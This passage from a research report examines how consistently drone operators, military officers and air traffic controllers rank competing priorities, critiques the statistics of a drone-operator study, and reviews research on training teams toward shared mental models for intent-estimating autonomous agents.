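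Diaconis and Graham also derived the variance of the total gap, which describes how widely random results spread around the average:

variance = (*n* + 1)(2*n*² + 7)/45

For nine goals, the variance is 10 × 169/45, or about 37.6. Dividing by 40² converts this to the divergence scale and gives 0.0235, for a standard deviation of 0.153. Schneider reports a smaller variance of 8/405, or about 0.0198, for a standard deviation of 0.141. Keeping only the largest term of the formula, 2*n*³/45, and using *n*²/2 = 40.5 as the maximum total gap gives the same value. The difference does not affect the study's comparison with chance, because Schneider used the exact distribution for that.

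### Priorities changed during each mission

Schneider first asked whether each operator's priorities changed during a mission. Seven operators flew three missions each, giving 21 cases. The two most different rankings in each case were typically more than 0.4 apart, by a statistically significant margin. No operator gave the same ranking twice within a mission.

The largest difference is weak evidence on its own. Six rankings form 15 pairs, and the most different pair will often be far apart even if the operator is merely inconsistent. The median divergence between an operator's rankings within a mission is more informative. It was significantly above 0.2 in every mission. It was significantly above 0.4 in 12 of the 21 cases, significantly below 0.4 in one, and not significantly different from 0.4 in the other eight.

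Changes from one ranking to the next were smaller and less regular. Every operator made some changes greater than 0.2 and others of 0.1 or less, and Schneider found no consistent pattern across operators. Schneider concludes that priorities evolve over several changes in the situation and don't necessarily shift much at any one of them. This would also fit Bratman's point that people often stick with a plan after circumstances change.

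Much of this movement was probably real, because the missions required such different things at different times. We can't tell how much from the study, though, because Schneider didn't plan for anyone to rank the goals twice in an unchanged situation. This happened once by mistake, when an experimenter took one operator's third and fourth rankings during the same situation in the third mission. Schneider used only the third ranking when preparing data for the estimator.

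### Agreement was better than chance, but loose

Schneider compared the operators at 19 points across the three missions. At each point, he calculated the divergence between every pair of operators who had given a ranking. The comparisons exclude one operator's data from the second mission because the simulator had failed and Schneider could no longer match that flight to the others.

At 17 of the 19 points, the spread of divergences differed significantly from what random rankings would produce, and Schneider concludes that operators agreed more than they would by chance. The other two points had rankings from only four operators. Four people form just six pairs, so a test would have had little power to detect agreement, and those two points are not good evidence that operators were ranking at random.

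The comparison with Schneider's thresholds was much less favorable. Divergence was significantly above 0.2 at all 19 points. It was significantly above 0.4 at 12 points, significantly below it at two, and not significantly different from it at five. Divergence between pairs of operators ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9 across the study.

These results are compatible. If typical divergence is about 0.45, operators agree far more than people who rank at random, but they still differ by more than Schneider's threshold for a significant difference of perspective. An agent that used one operator's ranking to serve another would often rank some important priorities wrongly.

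All seven operators came from one squadron, which probably made them more alike than drone operators in general. But they had only just learned to express their priorities as a ranking, and their inexperience may have added some disagreement. Schneider expects that more training in using the goals would help.

### Leaving out the most divergent operators

Schneider then checked whether a few people were responsible for most of the disagreement. For each mission, Schneider scored operators based on their median divergence from the others and removed the one with the highest score. This was operator 93 in the first mission, 57 in the second and 53 in the third. Repeating the comparison without them gave much better results.

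| Divergence compared with 0.4 | All usable data | Most divergent operator removed from each mission |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly above | 12 points | 4 points |
| Not significantly different | 5 points | 12 points |
| Significantly below | 2 points | 3 points |

Schneider calls the remaining operators cohesive and thinks that estimating intent for a role is likely feasible with further training. The exercise is useful as exploration because it suggests that most operators in a given mission were closer to one another than the full results imply, and that an estimator may need some information about the individual. But it has several weaknesses as evidence for agreement.

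Removing the person who is furthest from everyone else always lowers the average divergence, or leaves it unchanged if everyone is equally far apart. This is true even of random rankings. To show that the improvement is larger than chance would produce, Schneider would have to compare it with the improvement from removing the most divergent of seven random rankings. Schneider also chose whom to remove after seeing the results, so the improved figures are a poor guide to how closely a new group of operators would agree.

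The change in the table also mostly moved points into the middle row, "not significantly different from 0.4." Eight points stopped being significantly above 0.4, but only one more fell significantly below it. A point in the middle row may have a divergence close to 0.4, or there may be too little data to tell. Removing one operator leaves less data, since seven people form 21 pairs and six form 15. The pairs also overlap, so one unusual ranking affects six of the 21 comparisons, and the 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would. Even a divergence of exactly 0.4 would be an odd definition of agreement, given how Schneider describes that threshold.

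The most divergent operator was different in each mission, and three of the seven operators were the outlier at some point. If the disagreement came from one person's unusual mental model, we would expect that person to stand out every time, and a designer could perhaps build a separate estimator for them. Schneider reports that the order of the remaining operators' scores also changed after the outliers were removed, so the scores depended heavily on who else was in the group. An agent on a real aircraft would have to serve all of these operators, including on missions where they disagreed.

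A fairer check would be to remove each operator in turn and report the full range of results. The conclusion would be fairly robust if agreement looked reasonable whoever was removed. If it looked reasonable only without one particular operator, readers could see how much the conclusion depended on excluding that person.

### The order of goals that don't matter

Some of the measured disagreement may come only from Schneider's instruction to put irrelevant goals last in any order, and the size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose two operators agree completely about their first five goals and consider the same four goals irrelevant. Each puts those four at the bottom at random. The formula for the average total gap gives (4² − 1)/3 = 5 places, and 5/40 = 0.125. On average, the two operators will appear to differ by 0.125 even though they agree about everything that matters. The effect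 grows quickly with the number of irrelevant goals:

| Irrelevant goals, out of nine | Average divergence from their random order | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.292 | 0.45 |

Four goals could plausibly be irrelevant in some of the situations. For instance, searching effectively hardly matters during an attack, and arriving at a set time mattered only in the third mission. A divergence of 0.125 is above the level Schneider treats as negligible, so the instruction alone could have made operators who agreed appear to disagree.

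Subtracting 0.125 from the results would not show that operators agreed well, because they could beat chance without agreeing about much. Suppose that two operators again consider the same four goals irrelevant, but this time they order the other five at random as well. The top five goals contribute an average of 8 places and the bottom four contribute 5, so the average divergence is 13/40 = 0.325. This is less than half the divergence expected by chance and well below 0.4. Yet the operators share no view about the trade-offs that an autopilot would need to make. They have only recognized which goals the current part of the mission involves, which a designer could probably work out from the mission plan.

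Agreement better than chance is therefore easy to reach. If operators agreed on which four goals were irrelevant, their divergence couldn't exceed 0.5, and it would average 0.325 even if they ranked the other goals at random. So at the 12 points where divergence was significantly above 0.4, either very few goals were irrelevant or operators often disagreed about which ones were. The second would be a substantial disagreement about the situation.

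Operators also may not have arranged the irrelevant goals randomly. If the box on the left always listed the goals in the same order, operators in a hurry could have dragged the last few across in that order. Their lists would then match at the bottom, and the results would overstate how far the operators agreed.

### Better ways to measure agreement

The simplest improvement would be to let operators mark goals as irrelevant. Researchers could treat those goals as tied and give each one the average of the ranks they occupy. If two operators marked the same four of nine goals as irrelevant, each of those goals would have a rank of 7.5, and the operators would have a divergence of 0 if they ranked the other five identically. If one operator ranked a goal fifth and another marked it irrelevant, the difference would still add to their divergence. Sen (2011) extends the footrule to partial rankings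 and to lists that order only the top few items. Researchers would also have to recalculate the divergence expected by chance, because ties change the possible distances.

They could also give more weight to the top of the list. Kumar and Vassilvitskii developed distances of this kind for search engines, where a mistake among the first few results matters more than one near the end. The researcher sets a penalty for swapping each pair of neighboring positions. If every penalty is 1, the result is the ordinary footrule. If the penalties shrink toward the bottom of the list, rearranging the last few goals changes the distance very little. Kumar and Vassilvitskii also account for similarity between items, so swapping two nearly equivalent goals adds less to the distance than swapping two that would make the aircraft fly very differently.

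Researchers could apply a top-weighted distance to the 131 existing rankings, because it doesn't require operators to have marked anything as irrelevant, whereas allowing ties would require new data. But they would have to choose the distance's weights, and different weights could make the operators look more or less alike. They should therefore choose the weights before calculating any results, preferably based on how much each change in the ranking would alter what an agent does.

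The same approach would provide a better threshold than 0.4. An engineer could run an autopilot or route planner on two operators' rankings for the same situation and compare the flights. Whatever their divergence, the operators agree closely enough for that agent if the aircraft would follow nearly the same path at nearly the same speed, but not if it would stay quiet for one and rush in for the other. Researchers could then set the largest acceptable divergence in advance and test whether operators' divergence falls below it, which would avoid treating an inconclusive result as agreement. They would need many more than seven operators, with enough pilots and sensor operators to analyze each role separately.

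The most important missing measurement is how consistently one operator ranks the same situation. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, tested how stable people's decision strategies were in a map-based task, and extended the experiment from 10 tasks to 30 to examine this further. An experimenter could ask drone operators for a second ranking a few minutes after the first, before anything has changed, or have them fly a matching situation on another day. Asking again within minutes is easier, but operators might remember their first answer. Waiting for another day would give them time to forget it, though they might also learn from the first flight.

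Either would make the existing results easier to interpret. If an operator's two rankings of the same situation typically differ by 0.3, a divergence of 0.4 between two operators is close to the smallest anyone could expect, and a better estimator wouldn't help much. If an operator's own rankings typically differ by only 0.05, most of the 0.4 reflects a real difference between people, which a single estimate for the role couldn't capture.

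## Why rare and ambiguous situations pull operators apart

The drone operators' agreement depended partly on the stage of the mission. At the start of the third mission, the aircraft was on the wrong side of a thunderstorm with a fixed time to meet a convoy, and the operators' rankings varied widely. Toward the end, when they were supporting friendly troops under fire and then following the enemy trucks that fled, their rankings were much closer, with divergence below 0.4. Schneider suggests that operators agree more when they can draw on common mental models. On this reading, they could do so more easily in the "all too familiar" ending than in the opening, which was ambiguous and probably unusual.

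If that is right, an estimate for the whole role will be most reliable in situations that operators know well and least reliable in unusual ones, where an operator may be too busy to notice and correct a mistake.

### Other explanations for the contrast

Schneider offered this explanation after seeing the results. The missions were not designed to compare familiar situations with unfamiliar ones, and these are only two of the 19 points at which Schneider compared the operators. Several other explanations fit the results just as well.

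Schneider controlled the order in which operators flew the missions, but the events within a mission had to follow the story. By the end of a mission, the operators had ranked the goals several more times and may have become better at it. They had also heard the same radio calls and watched the same events, which gave them more in common to base a ranking on.

The ending may also have left operators with less to decide. An operator who has to track two fleeing trucks and mark their locations must make keeping them in sight a high priority, and a novice could work that out as easily as a veteran.

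Irrelevant goals could have exaggerated the disagreement at the start of the mission, when the aircraft was far from the area of operations and there was nothing yet to search for, watch or attack. If six of the nine goals were irrelevant, their random order alone would account for a divergence of about 0.29. Operator 53, whose rankings were the furthest from the others' in this mission, may also account for part of the contrast if his rankings were unusual mainly at the start.

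The ending was also less familiar to the sensor operators, who seldom flew close air support. If familiarity produces agreement, the four pilots should have agreed with one another more closely at that point than the sensor operators did.

The existing rankings could help separate these explanations. The first mission opens with routine surveillance of a compound. If agreement depends on familiarity, the operators should have agreed fairly well there from the start. If it depends on practice with the ranking, their first rankings should have been far apart in that mission too, especially among operators who flew it first.

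### Ambiguity, rarity and inconsistency

Schneider describes the opening as both ambiguous and infrequent, which are different problems. A situation is ambiguous if the cues fit several interpretations. It is rare, in the sense that matters here, if operators have no practiced response to it. Crews can have a practiced response even to an emergency that is very uncommon in flight, because they rehearse it.

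| | Operators have a practiced response | Operators have no practiced response |
|---|---|---|
| **The cues fit one reading** | Friendly troops under fire ask for support | A storm blocks the way to a meeting that can't be moved |
| **The cues fit several readings** | Somebody leaves a watched compound carrying a long object | An aircraft obeys some commands and ignores others |

The opening of the third mission seems to belong in the top right cell. The operators knew where the storm was and when they had to arrive, and could just make the meeting if they flew faster and navigated precisely. They had to decide how much to give up to arrive on time. More information about the storm might not have made their rankings agree, though it could easily do so for operators who disagree about what is happening.

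An operator's ranking can also change from one attempt to the next, which only repeating the ranking would reveal. If two pilots disagree but each ranks consistently, a designer could build a separate estimator for each. Those estimators would have little to learn if the pilots' rankings changed at every attempt because neither had a settled view.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run industrial systems, proposed in the 1980s that operators work at three levels. At the skill level, they act smoothly without conscious attention, as a pilot does when holding a steady turn. At the rule level, they recognize a sign and apply a stored rule, such as running a certain checklist when a particular light comes on. At the knowledge level, no stored rule fits, so they have to reason from their goals and their mental model of the system.

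Operators who have learned the same rules should agree as long as the rules apply. Holder cites an argument by Spiker and colleagues that shared "if X, then Y" rules allow Army teams to work without explicit communication. When no rule applies, each person falls back on a private mental model, and previously unimportant differences between those models begin to matter.

Operators may also disagree about whether the rules still cover the situation. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, describe two kinds of error from earlier research in nuclear power plants. Some operators kept following rules by rote when the situation called for something else, while others adapted without the knowledge to do it well. Two people in the same control room could therefore make opposite mistakes about the same event. Rules can also fall short outside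 emergencies. In a field study of technicians working with an expert system, the correct way to solve the problem departed from the planned procedure in 78 percent of cases.

Gary Klein developed a different account, the recognition-primed decision model, from interviews with fire commanders. He found that experienced people seldom compare options side by side. They recognize a situation as a certain type, which tells them what goals make sense, what cues to watch, what to expect next and how to respond typically. They imagine carrying out that response and adopt it if it seems workable. Two operators who see different types of situation will therefore start with different priorities. Both may answer quickly and confidently, so confidence would be a poor guide to whether they agree.

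Personality researchers put more weight on how much a situation constrains behavior. The psychologist Walter Mischel distinguished strong situations, which nearly everyone understands in the same way and which clearly reward one response, from weak ones, in which behavior depends more on people's habits and temperament. Almost every driver stops at a red light, but cautious drivers are more likely than hurried ones to stop at a yellow. If so, the same operators should differ in the same direction across many weak situations. For example, a cautious pilot would give avoiding damage to the aircraft a higher priority than other pilots do whenever the mission didn't specify how to rank it.

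The drone study gives this little support so far, since a different operator was furthest from the group in each mission. That isn't decisive, because an operator's distance from the group doesn't show the direction of the difference. One operator could be slightly more cautious than everyone else in all three missions without ever being the furthest from the group. Researchers also need to judge a situation's strength independently of the rankings. If they call a situation weak because operators disagreed in it, they can't use its weakness to explain the disagreement.

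The fourth explanation concerns framing, or what operators take an event to be about. The Swedish interviews about an unmanned wingman provide a good example. When the data link failed, the experts' usual first aim was to restore it. They diverged over what to do if they couldn't:

- Three fighter pilots and a ground operator regarded the loss as an acceptable risk. They would continue the mission and track the wingman by radar, and would reconsider only if it left its planned route.
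- Two specialists in unmanned aircraft regarded it as a danger to people on the ground. They would have the wingman abandon the mission and land, or crash in a designated area.
- One fighter pilot regarded it as a threat to the information on board, and was prepared to find the wingman and destroy it.

The researchers concluded that small differences in framing spread to the other levels of intent. All seven experts had the same three broad goals to choose from: complete the mission, keep people safe and protect information. Each framing put a different goal first, and the plans and actions followed from that goal. A drone operator who reframed an event in this way would probably reorder much of the goal ranking, not just swap two neighboring goals.

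Seven interviews are too few to show how common such splits are. The two specialists gave the same answer, so some of the difference may come from people's jobs. The four fighter pilots, who would do the work, split three to one. The interviewees may also have filled gaps in the scenario differently. It was set in a state between peace and war, which leaves a lot of room for assumptions about what an enemy might do.

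The four explanations overlap, and more than one could be true of the same event. But they lead us to expect different patterns:

| Explanation | Where operators should disagree most | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Rules run out | Situations without a practiced response | Slow answers, widely scattered rankings, and changes when operators rank again |
| Recognition differs | Cues that resemble several familiar situations | Separate groups of operators, each quick and confident |
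| The situation is weak | Little guidance or pressure toward one answer | The same people differing in the same direction across missions |
| Framing differs | Events whose meaning depends on the wider context | Large changes in the ranking, which disappear when operators learn the missing fact |

A scenario's complexity probably matters as well. Holder describes a 2002 analysis for the Australian defense department in which Murphy found that complexity affected how well soldiers understood their commander's intent. Results also varied between teams that worked on the same scenario, so complexity doesn't explain all of the differences.

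### Company commanders facing the unexpected

Shattuck's field experiment on commander's intent, which Shattuck and Woods report in more detail, shows how people who share training and a plan can still diverge. The participants were the battalion commander and four company commanders from each of four US Army battalions. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, and briefed them back to their battalion commander.

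An investigator read all the orders and wrote two unexpected events for each battalion, one that blocked a company's task and one that let the company finish early. The investigator designed both so that the statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response. Each battalion commander described what the company commanders should do. The company commanders, who hadn't heard this description, thought aloud on video as they decided what to do. The battalion commander then watched the recordings and judged whether their responses matched the description.

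Shattuck and Woods rejected six of the 17 responses that the battalion commanders had accepted. In three, the company commander had chosen to stay in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because the company commander had misread the information. In the other three, the response differed substantially, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 percent.

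The three coincidental matches show how estimating intent from behavior can fail. A program given only the decision to stay in place would count these officers as agreeing with their commanders, and would be wrong as soon as the situation changed.

The recordings also show how the mismatches arose. Company commanders who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the order and the statement of intent, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who didn't match it generally didn't mention the statement of intent. One planned to reposition the company without enough time, so the enemy would have caught it on the move. A few refused to act until they had more information. Others had the relevant facts about the enemy but didn't use them, or stuck to their assigned task when a major event nearby had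 put the whole battalion's goals at risk. In some cases the two officers meant different things by a standard term such as "delay".

Shattuck and Woods convincingly describe how intent gets lost, but their experiment doesn't directly test whether unexpected events cause disagreement, because every episode involved a surprise. To show that surprises lowered the match, the researchers would have needed the same officers to respond to events that the plan covered. The 34 percent figure is also imprecise. Even if we treat the 32 episodes as independent, the plausible range is about 20 to 52 percent, and they weren't fully independent because each company commander supplied two and each battalion commander judged eight.

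The experiment also compared subordinates with their superior, while an estimator for a role depends on agreement among peers. If four company commanders all responded alike, that would be a good result for an estimator, even if none of them did what the battalion commander wanted.

### Controllers facing the same conflict again

Research on air traffic controllers can separate disagreement from inconsistency, because the same people solved the same problem several times. In *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) tested five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees about to start on-the-job training. Each participant handled ten short traffic scenarios, four of which were the same scenario, mirrored and mixed with the others so that nobody would recognize it.

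In the repeated scenario, two aircraft flew at the same speed toward the same point, at right angles to each other. If the controller did nothing, they would come within five nautical miles of each other after 104 seconds. The researchers made the problem symmetrical so that neither aircraft was the obvious one to move. Participants could change headings and speeds but not altitudes.

Whether participants counted as consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. They counted people as consistent if they did the same thing in at least three of the four attempts. With only a few options, people would often meet that standard by chance, so the table also shows how many we would expect to meet it if everyone had chosen at random.

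| Description of the solution | Consistent participants, out of 14 | Expected from coin tosses | What the consistent participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft they turned first, and which way | 3 | About 3 | Two turned one aircraft right; one turned the other right |
| Whether they turned the chosen aircraft in front of the other or behind it | 11 | About 9 | Seven turned it behind; four turned it in front |
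| Which aircraft ended up behind | 8 | About 9 | Seven put the same aircraft behind; one did the opposite |

Participants were no more consistent than chance in the specific commands they chose. The clearest sign of a stable habit is in the middle row, where six people made the same choice all four times, compared with about two expected from coin tosses. Four of the six always went behind and two always went in front, so even those who were consistent differed from one another.

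Westin and colleagues suggest that the participants agreed about the traffic pattern they wanted but disagreed about how to produce it. One participant always sent the same aircraft behind the other, but did so twice by turning that aircraft and twice by turning the other. A program that used only the commands would classify this participant as indecisive. The evidence that the whole group shared a preference is weaker, though. Seven of the eight consistent participants favored the same pattern, but the other six participants had no clear preference.

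When choosing how to describe intent, designers should consider that people can agree on priorities and still act differently, especially when several actions serve those priorities equally well. An estimator that treats every difference in action as a difference in priorities will overestimate how much operators disagree.

Experience appeared to make people more consistent. All five experienced controllers had a steady habit of turning aircraft either in front or behind, compared with six of the nine trainees, though in groups this small, a difference like that would arise by chance almost a quarter of the time. The experienced controllers didn't all have the same habit.

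Timing also varied, with eight participants intervening within the same 15-second window on all four attempts and the other six spreading their interventions over 22 to 35 seconds. In *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*, Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues tracked controllers' eye movements and found large differences in what information the controllers used, when they acted and what they chose. Some disagreement may therefore begin with what people look at, before they evaluate it.

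Participants did not always describe their own preferences accurately. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, report the same group's answers to a questionnaire. Four people said they would send one of the aircraft behind the other, and nobody said they would do the reverse. In the simulator, the reverse was one of the most common solutions, and one version of it made up 34 percent of all solutions. Participants' ratings of their own consistency did correlate moderately with their actual consistency in turning aircraft in front or behind (0.49, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

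Two aircraft on crossing paths are a familiar and unambiguous situation for a controller, yet these controllers still disagreed. Agreement therefore requires more than familiarity. The situation also has to favor one answer, and the researchers had deliberately removed any reason to prefer one aircraft over the other. This finding makes it more plausible that the drone operators converged at the end of the third mission partly because they had fewer sensible options. The controller study can't show whether rarity or ambiguity would have increased the disagreement, because its central problem never varied.

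### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An average divergence doesn't show why operators disagree. Suppose six operators lose the link to an aircraft. Three think a mountain is blocking the signal, and three think an enemy is jamming it. The divergence averages 0.15 between operators who agree on the cause and 0.6 between those who don't. Six of the 15 pairs agree and nine don't, so the overall average is (6 × 0.15 + 9 × 0.6)/15 = 0.42. The average would be the same if all six operators blamed the mountain but each differed from the others by 0.42. Information about the jamming would help only in the first case.

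Researchers can distinguish these cases by collecting a little more at each pause. They can ask operators what kind of situation they are in, what they noticed that suggested it, and whether anything important to them is missing from the list of goals. They also need a second ranking of some situations, to find out how much each person varies. With that information, four causes leave different traces:

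| Cause | What the data should show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Operators who read it alike rank alike, and rankings converge when everyone learns the same facts | Supply the missing facts, or ask the operator which reading is right |
| A gap in training | Operators read it alike, but some give reasons that rest on mistaken or missing knowledge | Train the operators, then measure again |
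| A missing or unclear goal | Operators mention the same unlisted concern, or use one goal's name to mean different things | Revise the list and collect new rankings |
| Personal style | Operators share the reading, knowledge and vocabulary, and each keeps differing in the same direction | Adjust the estimate for the individual, or agree on a standard practice |

It makes sense to look first at how operators read the situation, because those who think they are in different situations may not disagree about priorities at all. Researchers can group operators by their readings, compare divergence within and between the groups, then shuffle people among the groups to see how often chance would produce as large a gap. This requires enough operators, because six people who split evenly can form only ten different pairs of groups, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in ten.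 Seven people who split four to three can form 35, which lowers the chance to about 3 percent. A study the size of Schneider's could therefore detect a very clear split at a single point, but not a moderate one.

It is better to question operators during the pause, because people asked afterward may describe a preference that doesn't match what they did, as the controllers' questionnaire suggests. But naming the situation may make operators think harder about it and change how they rank the goals. An experimenter could ask half of them to name it before ranking and half after, then check whether the order affects the rankings.

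Researchers shouldn't assume that poor training explains why operators respond differently. The officer who planned a move without enough time to complete it clearly lacked some knowledge, and better training would probably help. Refusing to act without more information could come from a gap in training or from the officer's temperament, and a single episode isn't enough to tell which. If the same officer hesitates on many different problems, including ones the officer understands well, temperament becomes the better explanation. The experienced controllers were all competent but had settled on different habits, so a difference between operators doesn't have to mean that one is poorly trained.

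Designers can easily mistake a goal they have left out for personal style. Some controllers preferred to turn both aircraft slightly instead of turning one a lot. One wrote "Divide the delay across the two aircraft", and Westin and colleagues report that others also thought this approach fairer or less intrusive. An agent could act on fairness between flights as a priority. If designers had listed only safety and efficiency, these controllers would have seemed to disagree with their colleagues for no reason.

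The term "delay" caused a similar problem for the company commanders, because two officers could accept the same order and expect different actions. In a ranking study, a sign of this problem would be that half of the operators rank a goal near the top and the other half rank it near the bottom, although they all describe the situation the same way. Asking each operator to explain the goal in their own words would show whether they disagree about its importance or only about its meaning.

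If operators still differ after all this, and each gives much the same ranking on another day, the remaining disagreement is probably personal style. Designers could then include the operator's identity in the estimate. However, Westin and colleagues point out that controllers hand work over to one another and need to understand what the previous person was doing and why. An assistant that reinforced each controller's habits could make that harder. When the choice has little practical effect, as when two aircraft could pass equally well either way, a shared convention may be simpler.

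Some operators will fit none of these descriptions because their rankings change from one attempt to the next in the same situation. More data won't reveal a consistent preference because they don't have one. In those situations, an agent could follow an agreed default, or it could ask the operator when the choice matters enough to justify the interruption.

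## Training operators toward common priorities

If operators disagree because some lack knowledge, or because they use a goal's name differently, better training should bring their rankings closer together. The operators in the drone study had very little training of this kind, because the nine goals were only one part of a short introduction. Schneider recommends building the goals into ordinary tactical instruction and running a larger study with more intensive training, but tested neither proposal. The case for training therefore depends on other experiments, mostly with teams of people who had no automation to direct.

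### How people come to share a mental model

A common syllabus gives operators shared knowledge. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, argue that well-trained military operators can assume much of what a colleague knows, though differences in background and experience remain. They distinguish facts and procedures, which are usually written down, from norms, which are mostly unwritten and harder to align. Priorities probably depend on both. A manual may specify the minimum safe altitude but is less likely to specify how much fuel a crew should burn to meet a convoy on time.

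People learn unwritten priorities largely from one another. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes three ways this happens. In construction, someone explains their own view. In co-construction, the others accept, reject or modify that view, sometimes reaching an idea that nobody started with. In constructive conflict, they argue over differences in interpretation until they resolve them. Van den Bossche and colleagues found that constructive conflict correlated significantly with the development of a shared model, while co-construction did not. The correlation doesn't prove that the arguments helped, but it is a reason to have operators explain their disagreements instead of only giving them the approved ranking.

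Shared mental models also fade, because people retain cognitive skills for a limited time. The review therefore recommends that teams train together regularly and hold briefings before or after their tasks.

### Experiments with human teams

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions on a desktop combat simulator. Each student separately compared concepts two at a time, and an algorithm calculated how similar the partners' networks of concepts were. Pairs with more similar models of the task and of teamwork later worked together and performed better. How well the pairs worked together accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance, which fits the idea that similar models help by making coordination easier.

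The effect may have been small. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) includes one study with 56 teams and a network measure, which is probably this one. In that study, similarity had a correlation of 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance. With 56 pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.13 to 0.39. The researchers also measured similarity without trying to create it, so some other difference between the pairs could explain the result.

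Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu ran an experiment that *Process mapping and shared cognition* lists among the first systematic attempts to train shared mental models. They put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person teams, each of which ran a simulated tank platoon. Some teams heard briefings from a leader, and some were trained in how the members' jobs fit together. Both affected the members' mental models, and better models led to better communication and performance. The links with performance were stronger when the battlefield was new to the team than when it resembled the one they had practiced on.

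That is encouraging, because agreement among operators matters most for estimating intent in unusual situations. But the students had learned a simple game shortly beforehand, whereas drone operators have years of habits that training would have to change. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to rank competing priorities.

Entin and Serfaty tried a lighter approach in 1999 with teams of naval officers in simulated combat. They taught the teams to recognize rising stress and switch to ways of coordinating that needed less talk. In one version, the leader also gave brief, periodic summaries of their view of the situation, so the others could anticipate what the leader would need. The training improved performance compared with the teams' earlier results and with a control group.

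A drone pilot could easily do something similar by naming the top two or three goals at the start of each phase of a mission. This would help the crew, and the intent agent could record the goals. But it would align the sensor operator's priorities with those of that particular pilot. Another pilot might announce different priorities in the same situation, and two well-coordinated crews would then disagree.

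Cross-training takes longer, because team members learn one another's roles. They may hear a colleague's job described, watch it being done, or do it themselves. In two experiments published in 2002, Marks, Sabella and colleagues found that cross-training gave members more similar models of how the team interacts, which improved coordination and made members readier to back one another up. Drone crews could apply this by having sensor operators fly the pilot's part of a strike, since the sensor operators in Schneider's study seldom flew close air support. If lack of exposure to the pilot's decisions caused some of the disagreement, this training should reduce disagreement between pilots and sensor operators more than disagreement among pilots.

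### How much similarity helps

In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of what team members know and how that knowledge is spread among them. The table shows how strongly different patterns of knowledge correlated with performance, after correcting for unreliable measurement.

| Pattern of knowledge | Correlation with team performance | Results combined |
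|---|---|---|
| All patterns together | 0.38 | 60 |
| Members' knowledge is similar | 0.30 | 28 |
| Members' knowledge is accurate | 0.34 | 15 |
| Members know different things, and know who knows what | 0.44 | 26 |

A correlation of 0.30 is useful but modest. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a team in the more similar half has about a 60 percent chance of being in the better-performing half.

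The benefit for drone crews could be smaller. When DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined similarity with accuracy, the correlation with performance was 0.25 for action teams, which include military crews, and 0.40 for decision-making teams. The correlation with how well members worked together was higher for action teams (0.33) than for decision-making teams (0.15). Perhaps shared knowledge helps action teams coordinate, but their results also depend on things coordination can't change, such as the enemy. The correlation with performance was also higher when people judged it (0.42) than when researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score (0.26), possibly because judges give credit to teams that look well coordinated, whatever they achieve.

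A training program could look successful on one measure of shared mental models and useless on another. In the smaller meta-analysis, which covered 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.27 between shared models and teamwork when researchers asked how closely concepts were related, but −0.05 when they used questionnaires or rating scales. The correlation with performance was higher for questionnaires and rating scales (0.39) than for judgments of how concepts were related (0.23). A ranking of priorities isn't quite like either kind of measure, so researchers can't assume that a program that improved scores on one of them would also reduce divergence.

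These studies compare people within a team, but an estimator also needs to know whether teams differ from each other. Two teams could each have very similar members and perform equally well, even though one always protects its fuel and the other always protects its ability to maneuver. A team-training researcher would count both as successes, but a single estimate for the role would fit at most one of them.

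### Training people and machines together

Preparation matters more when a team has little chance to adjust during the task. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) suggest that people and agents who work together only briefly, or over poor communication links, need extensive training and clear agreements about what each member will do. Drone crews sometimes lose their link to the aircraft altogether, and the agents on board must then manage without new instructions.

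Nikolaidis and Shah adapted cross-training to a person and a robot in 2013. The person placed screws and the robot drilled them, and they swapped roles during training in a virtual environment. The robot learned what to expect from the person by watching them place screws. When the person took over the drilling, the robot learned how they wanted its job done, for example whether to drill each screw immediately or wait until all of them were in place. The study had 36 participants, some of whom instead trained the robot by rewarding its actions. When participants later worked with a real robot, the cross-trained teams spent 71 percent more time moving simultaneously than the reward-trained teams, and the people in them spent 41 percent less time idle.

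Swapping roles lets people demonstrate preferences that they might find hard to describe. An operator could demonstrate theirs by taking over from the autopilot for a few minutes, first with a threat nearby and then without one. However, the robot learned each person's preferences separately. The experiment shows how a machine can adapt to an individual, but it gives no evidence that the individuals came to share the same preferences.

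In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) taught people about the machine instead. Sixty people from a university, nearly all of them regular video game players, each flew a simulated aircraft alongside an agent that flew another. They had to identify targets and the weapons that hostile targets carried, which meant flying close enough to be hit. The agent's aircraft could take more damage than the person's. One group read a six-page model card that explained how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. A second group had a practice round with the agent, and a third had only basic instructions. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

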